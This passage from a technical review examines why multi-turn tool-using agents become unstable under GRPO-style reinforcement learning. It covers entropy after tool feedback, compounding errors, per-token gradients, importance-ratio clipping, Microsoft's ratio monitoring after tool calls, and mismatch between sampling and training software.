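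The experiment found the opposite. It scored each model on 200 of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. After GRPO, models with and without the extra training were about equally certain of the first few tokens of a command, but the model that had learned to predict feedback had higher entropy later in the command, in the arguments, flags and file paths. In one successful attempt, it varied an emulator's launch settings one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. However, the experiment measured entropy by position within a command, not by distance from the last feedback, so it does not directly contradict the claim.

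### Three comparisons behind one term

Papers on unstable training often blame "distribution shift", but they use the term for at least three different comparisons:

| What the model or software produces or meets now | What it is compared with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's current input | Text from pretraining | An error message in the middle of a solution |
| States that the current policy reaches | States that earlier versions of the policy reached | More failed programs late in training |
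| Token probabilities from the sampling software | Token probabilities from the training software, for the same weights and input | Small numerical differences |

Xue and colleagues focus mainly on how the current input differs from pretraining text. They even avoid chat templates when training base models, because the special tokens would also differ from that text. Instead, they put a plain prefix, "Code Execution Result:", before tool output.

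Deng and colleagues use a slightly different and weaker definition, calling feedback out-of-distribution because it comes from outside the model's own generative distribution. Their search agents read passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a common source of pretraining text. The model would not have written such a passage at that point, but its training data probably included many like it. Error messages are also common on programming forums. Much feedback may therefore be unusual only in where it appears, and it isn't obvious that this alone should make the model's next words less predictable.

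The states a policy reaches can change even when all feedback is ordinary text. In one run by Bai and colleagues, the share of programs that ran without errors rose for about 100 steps and then steadily declined. The decline became steeper as they raised the limit on tool interactions from two to four during the run. The interpreter worked the same way throughout, but the later policy read more error messages than the earlier one. *TurnOPD* (2026) points out that within a single trajectory, too, the states a policy reaches depend on its earlier actions.

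The difference between sampling and training software, known as training-inference mismatch, can arise without any feedback. Evidence for one of these shifts therefore does not show that the others are present, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### Measurements from one turn to the next

Xue and colleagues illustrate their claim by plotting the probability of every token in a four-turn trajectory. The feedback in the early turns contains extremely unlikely tokens. The model's own tokens have high probabilities in the first turn, but stretches of unlikely tokens appear in the second and third. The fourth response is nonsense, made up of extremely unlikely tokens.

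This order fits the explanation, but the fourth turn directly follows a void turn, so its input contained a broken response from the model as well as the tool's output. Either could have caused the nonsense. A second example, from a competition problem about tangent circles, has corrupted text both in the void turn and after it. These are case studies of failures, so they don't show how often successful trajectories contain similar stretches of unlikely tokens.

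Deng and colleagues measured how unpredictable tokens were using negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, which is 0.11 for a token with probability 0.9 and 4.6 for a token with probability 0.01. They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the first 50 training questions from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. In both models, negative log-likelihood rose with each additional round of search.

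The trend supports the claim, with two reservations. Questions that need more searches may be harder, and a model's output may be less predictable on hard questions regardless of the search results in its context. Uncertainty also has to be averaged per token, because the total for a whole response rises with its length.

Deng and colleagues also tracked the likelihood of the model's first and second actions during training. At first, the second action was less likely than the first, which is consistent with search results making the model less certain. Around step 110, the order reversed because the likelihood of the first action had fallen faster. No feedback comes before the first action, so unfamiliar feedback cannot directly explain its decline. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to the way GRPO penalises failed trajectories.

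*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy in two agents, one using a search engine and the other a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in the reasoning, before any tool call, but stayed below the level that followed feedback.

The results of Dong and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues are closely related, because when a policy scores text it has just sampled at the standard temperature of 1, its average negative log-likelihood equals its average entropy. A rise in either can mean that the model is confused or that it has many reasonable ways to continue. For example, if the model is equally likely to use any of 20 good phrasings, and each starts with a different token, each of those tokens has a probability of only 5 per cent.

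Dong and colleagues found that search results raised entropy more than Python output did. They suggest this is because search results contain informative text, while Python output consists of deterministic numbers. But a deterministic number can still be very hard for a language model to predict, and a sentence from an encyclopedia may be easier to predict yet leave the model less certain what to do next. The number of sensible next steps may therefore matter more than how surprising the feedback was, since a retrieved passage can suggest several new searches, while a computed value often settles a question.

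### Evidence from teachers and students

Further measurements come from on-policy distillation, in which a small student model acts in an environment and learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. The student trains on its own trajectories, as in reinforcement learning, but without a reward.

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on ALFWorld's household tasks by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with two different teachers. With both, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew from turn to turn. For smaller students, the divergence also grew during training, and the success rate fell to almost zero.

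Longer responses might explain part of the growth in divergence from turn to turn, because the smaller students wrote more in later turns and a divergence summed over a whole response increases with length. Longer inputs probably do not explain it, because the prompts list only the most recent steps (two in the evaluation settings).

It is also unclear whether the growth comes from the student failing to imitate the teacher or from the teacher being uncertain in states it would never have reached itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave this open and argue that errors accumulate over turns in either case. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning, which has no teacher. If the growth comes mainly from the teacher's uncertainty, it is little evidence of how certain the student is.

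Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The teacher's perplexity rose with each turn, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

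The teacher then wrote every turn at the start of training, gradually fewer as training went on, and none in the last fifth. This lowered the teacher's perplexity on the student's text at every turn, with a larger drop in later turns. Across three students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, success rates were on average 25.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary distillation. The result suggests that better early turns keep later ones closer to the teacher's distribution. However, the students also became better at imitating the teacher, which would lower its perplexity even if they started from the same states.

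The gap between teacher and student does not always grow with the number of turns. In *ATOD* (2026), an untrained student with 1.7 billion parameters already differed greatly from its teacher in the first few turns on ALFWorld, and training reduced the gap substantially. A student that has not learned how to begin a task can differ from its teacher before any errors accumulate.

### How small departures add up

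The number of turns could matter so much because a small risk in each turn compounds. Suppose that an agent has a 5 per cent chance in each turn of leaving the states it can handle, and that it never returns. The share of trajectories still within those states after $n$ turns is $0.95^n$, which is about 60 per cent after 10 turns and 8 per cent after 50.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never returns. Let $d$ be the chance of leaving in each turn and $r$ the chance that an agent that has left comes back. The share on course is then

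$$s_n = \frac{r}{r+d} + \frac{d}{r+d}\,(1-d-r)^n$$

With $d$ at 5 per cent, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of recovery per turn | On course after 10 turns | On course after 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |

If an agent recovers from one in five errors each turn, it is hardly worse off after 50 turns than after 10. These numbers are illustrative, and a real agent's chances will vary from turn to turn. If Xue and colleagues are right, each departure makes the next one more likely and recovery less likely, so the decline would be steeper than the formula gives.

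Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the accumulation of errors. In one, the student attempted only the first few turns of a task, and the number of turns allowed increased during training. In the other, the teacher carried out most of a successful trajectory and the student finished it, and the student's share grew over time. Both methods raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average success rate across three environments from near zero to between 18 and 19 per cent. This fits the idea that errors accumulate, but shorter tasks are also easier to learn for other reasons.

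### When unlikely text is useful

Feedback tokens can have low probability without anything being wrong. In the Horner problem, the model may have given the interpreter's result, $v_1 = -7$, a low probability because it could not do the calculation reliably. A model that could always predict a tool's output would not need the tool. The improbable feedback tokens in the plot by Xue and colleagues are therefore expected, and only the unlikely tokens in the model's own later responses are evidence of harm.

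Models also differ in how well they use tools. Xue and colleagues report that the base model Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, scored 51.9 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when it reasoned in text. With access to an interpreter, it scored 18.0 per cent. Bai and colleagues report that an interpreter raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been trained extensively on mathematics and instructions, from 27.3 to 40.2 per cent over five mathematics tests. These results are consistent with the idea that unfamiliar formats cause difficulty, but the base model also had to follow a different prompt and write complete programs, so feedback may not have caused its drop.

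Several training methods make use of the uncertainty that follows a tool call. Dong and colleagues compare the entropy after each call with the entropy at the start of the trajectory. If it has risen enough, their method samples several continuations from that point, so training can compare different reactions to the same feedback. The method outperformed algorithms that sample only whole trajectories and used half as many tool calls.

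In *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) accept that feedback shifts the model's input and makes training unstable. Yet they strengthen training on the most uncertain tokens after a tool call by increasing the size of their advantage. They also remove wrong trajectories in which every tool call failed, and questions where all attempts had the same outcome. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient norm fluctuated less than with Xue and colleagues' void-turn filter. Training can therefore be stable despite high entropy after feedback, at least when the least informative data is removed.

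*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that its better-performing agents kept higher entropy, while a weaker agent's entropy collapsed early. Raising the upper clipping limit to encourage exploration sped up early progress, but too high a limit slowed later learning, and excessive entropy made training unstable.

### Whether agents recover

Agents often recover from errors. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses from their trained model to 60 competition problems. Of the 345 correct responses, 39.4 per cent contained at least one program that failed to run, compared with 64.0 per cent of the 615 incorrect responses.

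By these figures, about 26 per cent of the responses with a failed program were correct, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of the problems, since harder problems lead to both more failed programs and more wrong answers.

The model seldom recovered by repairing its code. In only about 5 per cent of the correct responses, an earlier program failed and the last one ran. In roughly a third, the last program failed and the model still gave the right answer. The larger model trained by Xue and colleagues, with 32 billion parameters, corrected errors in 38 per cent of its correct responses, as judged by another language model. Both results come from mathematics problems solved over a few turns, where an error message does not change the problem. Recovery may be harder when a mistaken action deletes a file or buys the wrong product.

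The best-known theory of compounding errors is about imitation learning, where a model learns from an expert's trajectories and then acts alone. After its first mistake, the model may reach a state the expert never visited, so it has had no training in how to continue. The theory applies less directly to reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its own training trajectories and so also trains on the states that follow its mistakes.

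The distillation experiments give some idea of how much this matters. In the ALFWorld tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter student had a success rate of 32 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful trajectories, and 66 per cent after learning from the teacher on the student's own trajectories. The second method also gave the student the teacher's full token probabilities, so the choice of states alone does not explain the gain.

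Reinforcement learning provides less guidance than a teacher. The policy can learn to recover from a mistake only if some of its attempts after that mistake succeed. If all of them fail, GRPO can make the failed continuations less likely, but it has no successful ones to reinforce.

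## From improbable words to exploding gradients

Environment feedback can make a policy sample unlikely tokens more often. Xue and colleagues argue that these tokens cause the spikes in gradient norm that accompany collapse, and they support this with a formula for the gradient that a single token contributes. Two factors in the formula depend on the token's probability. One has a small upper bound, but the other can grow almost without limit when the trajectory has a negative advantage.

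### The gradient of one token

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the policy samples token $c$, the logarithm of its probability is

$$\ln P(c) = z_c - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the first term is 1 with respect to $z_c$ and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_j$ is $-P(j)$. Together they give

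$$\frac{\partial \ln P(c)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - P(c) & \text{if } j = c \\ -P(j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To make $c$ more likely, an update therefore raises the logit of $c$ and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. A negative advantage reverses the direction of each change.

The length of this vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, expands the squares to get

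$$\sqrt{(1-P(c))^2 + \sum_{j \neq c} P(j)^2} = \sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

The last sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples from the distribution are the same token. It is 1 when the policy puts all its probability on one token and close to 0 when the probability is spread over many tokens.

### Proposition 3.1, factor by factor

Xue and colleagues use this result in their Proposition 3.1, which gives the size of the gradient that one token contributes, measured at the logits:

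$$\|\nabla_{z_t} J\|_2 = \frac{m_{i,t}}{n_i}\, \rho_{i,t}\, g_{i,t}\, |\hat{A}_i|\, S_{i,t}$$

Here $S_{i,t}$ stands for the square root derived above.

They state the formula without proof, but it follows quickly from the clipped objective. Where clipping is inactive, the token's term in the objective is $\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$ times its weight in the average, and only the importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ depends on the current policy. This ratio is $P(c)$ divided by a constant, so its derivative is $\rho_{i,t}$ times the derivative of $\ln P(c)$, whose length is the square root in the formula. The formula omits the constant factor $1/G$ from averaging over the group.

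- $m_{i,t}/n_i$ is the mask divided by the number of policy tokens in the trajectory, so each token counts for more in a trajectory that breaks off early.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio.
- $g_{i,t}$ is a gate, equal to 0 where clipping removes the token from the gradient and 1 elsewhere.
- $|\hat{A}_i|$ is the size of the advantage. In a group of $G$ trajectories it cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 3.9 for the groups of 16 that Xue and colleagues sampled.
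- $S_{i,t}$ depends only on the policy's probabilities at that position.

The advantage can also inflate gradients when several agents train together. *Dr. MAS* shows that if agents with very different rewards share one mean and standard deviation, an agent whose rewards are far from the shared mean gets consistently large advantages, which make its gradient larger. A single policy trained on groups of attempts at the same prompt does not have this problem.

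### A term with a ceiling

The square root takes these values in three examples:

| Policy's probabilities | $P(c)$ | Collision probability | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token likely, the rest spread thinly | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Sampled token unlikely, another token at 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The unlikely token in the second row contributes about 14 times as much as the likely token in the first. But neither $1 - 2P(c)$ nor the collision probability can exceed 1, so the square root is at most $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The square root alone therefore cannot make gradients explode, though it can keep them large for as long as the policy samples unlikely tokens.

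The term is largest when a confident policy samples an unlikely token. A flat distribution gives 1.00 rather than 1.38, but it makes unlikely tokens much more common. If feedback makes the policy less certain, the typical contribution therefore still increases, up to a limit. Averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, the square of the term is 1 minus the collision probability. This average is 0.19 for the distribution in the first row and 0.999 for the one in the third.

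The proposition describes the gradient at the logits, whereas engineers plot the gradient of the model's parameters. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) connects the two by assuming that each layer can stretch or shrink a signal only within fixed limits. Under this assumption, the size of the gradient that a token produces at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - P(c)$. These multiples are products over many layers, so they may be very far apart.

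When they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles using GRPO, the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - P(c)$. This supports using logits as a guide in an ordinary run, but it doesn't show whether the relationship still holds in a run that is breaking down.

### The ratio that clipping leaves free

Xue and colleagues attribute the spikes themselves to the importance ratio, which clipping leaves free to rise when the advantage is negative.

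Suppose a token had probability 0.00001 when the policy sampled it, and later updates on the same batch raise this to 0.001, giving a ratio of 100. If the advantage is −0.58 and another token at the same position has probability 0.95, the product of ratio, advantage and square root has magnitude 100 × 0.58 × 1.38, or about 80. For a token in the same trajectory with probability 0.9 and a ratio of 1, the magnitude is 0.058. The improbable token therefore contributes about 1,400 times as much.

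Only improbable tokens can have such ratios, because no probability can exceed 1. A token sampled at probability 0.5 cannot have a ratio above 2.

Xue and colleagues write that even a small update can make the ratio explode, but the update is small only in its effect on the token's probability, which changes by less than 0.001. For the ratio to reach 100, the token's logit has to rise by about 4.6 relative to the others, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.99. This has to happen within a few updates, because the ratio resets to 1 with each new batch. Xue and colleagues made four updates per batch, or 16 if the four PPO epochs in their settings were full passes over the data.

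*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that small updates are enough to produce ratios of 100. It derives that after a small update, the variance of the ratio is approximately proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability when sampled. Its measurements closely match this formula, which gives a token with probability 0.00001 only 1.23 times the variance of a token with probability 0.1. Ratios of 100 must come from larger changes or from rare exceptions that the approximation does not describe.

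Such exceptions occurred in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on single-turn mathematics. The average ratio was 1.0002, and only 0.215 per cent of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. Responses of at least 1,024 tokens made up 64 per cent of the samples but contained 84 per cent of the tokens with a negative advantage and a high ratio, which suggests that agents with long trajectories are more exposed to such tokens.

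Plain GRPO still raised the larger model's average score on three mathematics competitions from 17.3 to 34.5 per cent, so a run can contain a ratio of 40 and greatly improve the model anyway.

Negative advantages are also common in agent training. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that they outweighed positive ones for almost all of a search agent's training.

### How a punished token can become more likely

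A token's ratio can rise even when its negative advantage pushes its probability down. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others.

For example, suppose one successful and three failed attempts at the Horner problem all contain the same unusual line of code. With GRPO, the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. If the optimiser processes the successful attempt in the first part of the batch, the update makes the line more likely in similar contexts, including those in the failed attempts. When the optimiser reaches the failed attempts, the line's tokens have ratios above 1 and negative advantages.

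Penalizing a token also raises the logits of the other tokens at the same position in proportion to their probabilities, so an improbable token gains very little. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing an improbable token tends to concentrate probability on the tokens that were already likely. Large ratios are therefore more likely to come from updates at other positions.

Yang and colleagues measured how strong such side effects are. In one test, updating only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those high-probability tokens directly. An ordinary update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of those with probabilities above 0.75.

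Probabilities thus often move in the wrong direction. But the test covers probable tokens after a single update, and this is far from showing that an improbable, punished token becomes a hundred times more likely. Xue and colleagues do not report the ratios of the tokens behind any particular spike, so this step in their explanation remains a plausible inference.

### Dual clipping

A direct remedy is to limit the ratio under a negative advantage too. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for an agent that plays the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their training data came from many policies that could differ considerably from the current one, so very large ratios were a practical problem. For negative advantages, their dual-clip PPO replaces the token's term in the objective by

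$$\max\big(\min(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}),\ c\hat{A}\big)$$

where $c$ is a constant above 1. With $c = 3$, a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the term is −3 instead of −5. It stays at −3 if the ratio changes slightly, so the token's gradient is zero.

Dual clipping therefore prevents a spike by dropping the token from the update. But the derivation in *UP* (2026) shows that once the ratio passes $c$, the token's own gradient no longer lowers its probability. The token may stay too likely until other updates make it less likely or the policy samples it again in a new batch.

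Other systems use similar limits. *DCPO* (2025) caps the ratio at 10 whether the advantage is positive or negative. *S^3-R1* (2026) uses the bound from Ye and colleagues to stabilise a search agent, but also raises the upper clipping limit and rewards higher entropy, so its results do not isolate the effect of the bound.

Liu and Chen compared different caps with the other settings held constant. On the 4-billion-parameter model, dual clipping with $c = 3$ scored 34.5 per cent, the same as plain GRPO. A tighter cap of 1.2 for negative advantages raised the score to 37.7 per cent. They attribute the damage to a few extreme ratios, but a cap of 3 would already have removed those, so the gain more likely came from capping the larger number of tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3. They trained with a single random seed and without tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well dual clipping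 would protect an agent from collapse.

### Gradient-norm clipping

Most training software also limits the size of the whole gradient. If the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold, the software scales the gradient down until its norm equals the threshold. Xue and colleagues used a threshold of 1, and their multi-turn run still collapsed. The spikes in their plots presumably show the norm before this scaling. If so, the parameters changed much less than the spikes suggest.

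Scaling limits the length of the update but leaves its direction unchanged. Suppose one token contributes a vector of length 80 and all the others together contribute a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. After the update is scaled to length 1, the useful contribution from the other tokens has a length of only about 0.0125. The policy takes a small step, but almost entirely in the direction of the one bad token. If this happens once, the main loss is what the policy would have learned from that batch, but if it happens repeatedly, learning may stall or the policy may drift in a harmful direction.

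Scaling also cannot repair a gradient that has become NaN, as in *Dr. MAS*, because NaN multiplied by any number is still NaN.

### Failures that large ratios do not explain

Xue and colleagues tested whether extreme ratios caused the collapse by filtering data out of the loss. Removing the data with the highest ratios raised the best score on the 2024 AIME from 20.8 to 26.3 per cent, and removing the least probable tokens raised it to 23.3 per cent. Neither filter stopped the spikes, and both scores were well below the 50.5 per cent reached by filtering out void turns.

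They argue that thresholds for ratios and probabilities are hard to tune, and that neither filter stops correct early turns from being penalised when a trajectory fails. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the case that large ratios are the main cause. The timing in RAGEN also weakens it, since the gradient spiked only after the average reward had stopped rising.

In on-policy training with one update per batch, every ratio is 1 in theory, so the product of ratio, advantage and square root cannot exceed about 5.5 in a group of 16. Yet such runs have also collapsed, including some in ByteDance's *When Speed Kills Stability*, one of several studies collected in Lu's *LLM-RL Training Stability* (2025). Large gradients could still arise if many improbable tokens push the parameters in the same direction, or if the network greatly amplifies the gradient between the logits and the parameters.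 The ratio could also be wrong if the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same token.

At the other extreme, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates on each batch in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on single-turn mathematics. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the run was stable but levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average probability ratio of tokens with negative advantages fell sharply, because the policy kept suppressing the same failed responses. This is the opposite of the rise that Xue and colleagues describe.

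Tian and colleagues then looked for the harmful tokens. In each failed response, they found the first token whose ratio had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001. Masking the other tokens after this first one prevented collapse, whereas masking only the tokens below the threshold did not.

Their explanation is that the current policy would hardly ever write the text before those later tokens, but GRPO still updates them at full strength because it uses only each token's own ratio. Small changes can also add up. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 0.995, well within the clipping range, the whole passage has become about 150 times less likely. Late turns in an agent's trajectory follow long passages like this, so the problem may be worse for agents, although Tian and colleagues did not test this.

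The experiment does not rule out Xue and colleagues' explanation. The later tokens that Tian and colleagues masked included every one with a ratio above the threshold, and some of these ratios may have been very high. The batches were also far older than those in most agent training.

### Microsoft's measurements after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) is one of the few published analyses that measure the ratios following tool calls separately from the rest. Aditya Challapally, who leads post-training research for Microsoft's Copilot agents, published it after seeing long training runs deteriorate while the usual graphs looked normal.

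He describes the contexts that an agent meets in training as a mixture:

$$d(s) = (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{text}}(s) + \alpha\, d_{\text{tool}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a context, $d_{\text{text}}$ is the distribution of contexts without tool output, $d_{\text{tool}}$ is the distribution of contexts that follow a tool call, and $\alpha$ is the share of contexts drawn from $d_{\text{tool}}$. This share grows during training. A reference policy often assigns low probability to what the agent writes after a tool call, so as $\alpha$ grows, more updates involve ratios with very small denominators.

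Large ratios matter because the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the average squared ratio. If 999 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, the average ratio is only 1.1, but the average squared ratio is 11, and that one token accounts for about 91 per cent of it.

Challapally tested the idea on a small scale with an instruction-tuned open model that used tools over many turns. For each token, he took the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.69 for a ratio of either 2 or 0.5. He then tracked the 95th percentile of these values, which only 5 per cent of tokens exceed, separately for text-only contexts and for contexts after a tool call. The percentile stayed fairly stable or fell in text-only contexts but rose steadily after tool calls, with no corresponding spikes in the average loss, reward or entropy. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed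 the rise.

He also tracked the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted tokens would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. It is usually the square of the sum of the ratios, divided by the sum of their squares. In the example above, the effective sample size of the 1,000 tokens is only about 110. It fell as the extreme ratios grew, but Challapally treats it only as supporting evidence because it depends heavily on the length of the measurement window and the structure of the batch.

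The method uses little enough compute to run throughout training. The software keeps percentiles over a rolling window, splits them into tokens before and after tool calls, and combines them across machines. An engineer can then act before the averages change, either by limiting the KL divergence or by returning to an earlier version of the model. Microsoft released the tools as open source, and Hugging Face has added them to TRL, its library for training language models.

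The results fit the idea that tool output leads to unstable updates, but they differ in important ways from the mechanism that Xue and colleagues propose. Taking the absolute value hides whether the ratio rose or fell. A 95th percentile would not show a single token in 1,000 with a ratio of 100, so the measured rise must involve a much larger share of tokens. The formula in the post also divides by the token's probability under a reference policy rather than the policy that sampled it. If that reference is a frozen earlier model, the ratio will grow whenever the agent learns to behave differently after tool calls, even if training is healthy.

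Challapally writes that the experiments were short, limited in scale and designed to show the pattern clearly, not to provide statistical power. He claims only that extreme ratios appeared after tool calls and shrank when tool output was constrained, which he says matches what he has seen in longer runs. He expects the effect to matter less where tools return text in a narrow, fixed format or where the variety of interactions stops growing early in training.

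## When the sampling and training software disagree

In on-policy training, every importance ratio should equal 1, but two programs run the policy. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang samples text quickly, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Even with the same weights and input, they assign slightly different probabilities to the next token.

This training-inference mismatch makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. In multi-turn training, the training software can also receive different tokens from those the model sampled. Researchers disagree about how often such errors start a collapse rather than merely accompany one.

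### Four failed runs with tools

In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance published *When Speed Kills Stability*, a post about four failed GRPO runs. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to reason with tools over several turns. Each training step sampled 1,024 trajectories, 16 for each of 64 prompts. The on-policy runs used the whole batch for one update, while the off-policy runs split it into four updates of 256 trajectories.

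All four runs learned steadily for a while, then collapsed as the gradient norm suddenly exploded. Standard fixes did not help. The on-policy failures were more informative because those runs made only one update per batch, so old data could not have caused the collapse. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected the software underneath the algorithm.

Evidence that points more directly at the software comes from changing the hardware. Lu, who summarised the study in December 2025, gives the KL divergence between the two programs on three types of GPU:

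| GPU | KL divergence between sampling and training software |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

According to Lu, training that collapsed on L20 GPUs could become stable at once when the researchers resumed it from a saved checkpoint on H20s. The algorithm stayed the same, which suggests that the hardware contributed to the collapse. However, resuming also changes the random samples that follow, so a fair control would resume from the same checkpoint on L20s.

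Liu and colleagues have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and to correct several derivations and readings of figures. Lu's summary may reflect the original version, so the hardware figures are best treated as provisional.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Inference engines and training frameworks use different GPU kernels, which add numbers in different orders. A single kernel may also change its order depending on how many requests it processes together.

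The programs may also store numbers at different precisions. Many inference engines use an 8-bit format, FP8, to save time and memory, while the training framework uses the 16-bit format BF16. In LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), the mismatch from this combination grew with model size, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Each expert is either selected or not, so if two have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make one program use the first and the other use the second. The model in *T1*, a terminal agent from Tencent, has 122 billion parameters and selects 8 of 256 experts at each of 48 layers, so the selections can differ in many places.

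Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens hold 90 per cent of the probability, the sampler picks a token of probability 0.45 half the time. The training software still computes 0.45 unless it discards the same tokens. Lu reports that, for this reason, DeepSeek-V3.2 records which tokens are discarded during sampling and discards them again in training.

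Most of these differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduced an exactly matched inference engine called VeXact, traces one sentence from Qwen3-8B. The sampler produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the two programs almost agreed at most positions. After "states", however, the training software's most likely continuation was a colon and a blank line, with a probability of about 0.56. In a related training run in the same paper, the largest difference in a batch could reach about 1 in log probability, or a factor of 2.7 in probability, while the average stayed small.

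Stale weights, which are common in asynchronous training, make the sampling and training software give different probabilities even when the two programs match perfectly. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system from RadixArk, measures a group's staleness as the current weight version number minus the oldest version number used for any turn in the group. Staleness and numerical mismatch multiply in the importance ratio, but clipping was designed for changes in the policy. The VeXact study cites work by Marek and Ryabinin in which corrections that handled staleness failed under numerical mismatch.

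### Why improbable tokens suffer most

According to Lu, the mismatch is worst for low-probability tokens. When the sampler picks a token with a probability near zero, the training software may give it a probability several orders of magnitude lower. Environment feedback may therefore worsen the mismatch, since unfamiliar tool output can lead the model to write more low-probability tokens.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that this description combines: how much the programs disagree, and how much the disagreement changes the ratio of their probabilities. They measure disagreement in log-odds, which for a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for the sampled token, $q$ the sampler's probability, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds.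 The mismatch ratio $k$ is then

$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the effect for likely tokens:

| Training probability $p$ | Ratio $k$ if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Ratio $k$ if $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.001 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 19.9 |

In a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between $\varepsilon$ and the token's probability. As $1-p$ varied over six orders of magnitude, the median displacement stayed at zero and the spread changed by less than a factor of two. The programs therefore disagree about equally at all levels of confidence, but the same disagreement changes the ratio more when the token is improbable. If tool output makes a policy less certain, the ratios will become less reliable even though the software handles tool output no worse than other text.

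Even for very improbable tokens, where $k$ approaches $e^{\varepsilon}$, an ordinary displacement of 0.1 changes the ratio by only about 10 per cent. Differences of several orders of magnitude require much larger displacements. Yu and colleagues found a long tail of such displacements in mixture-of-experts models, and the tail grew as the programs selected different experts at more layers. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the displacements stayed close to zero. Qwen3-14B is dense, so expert routing cannot have caused the ByteDance failures.

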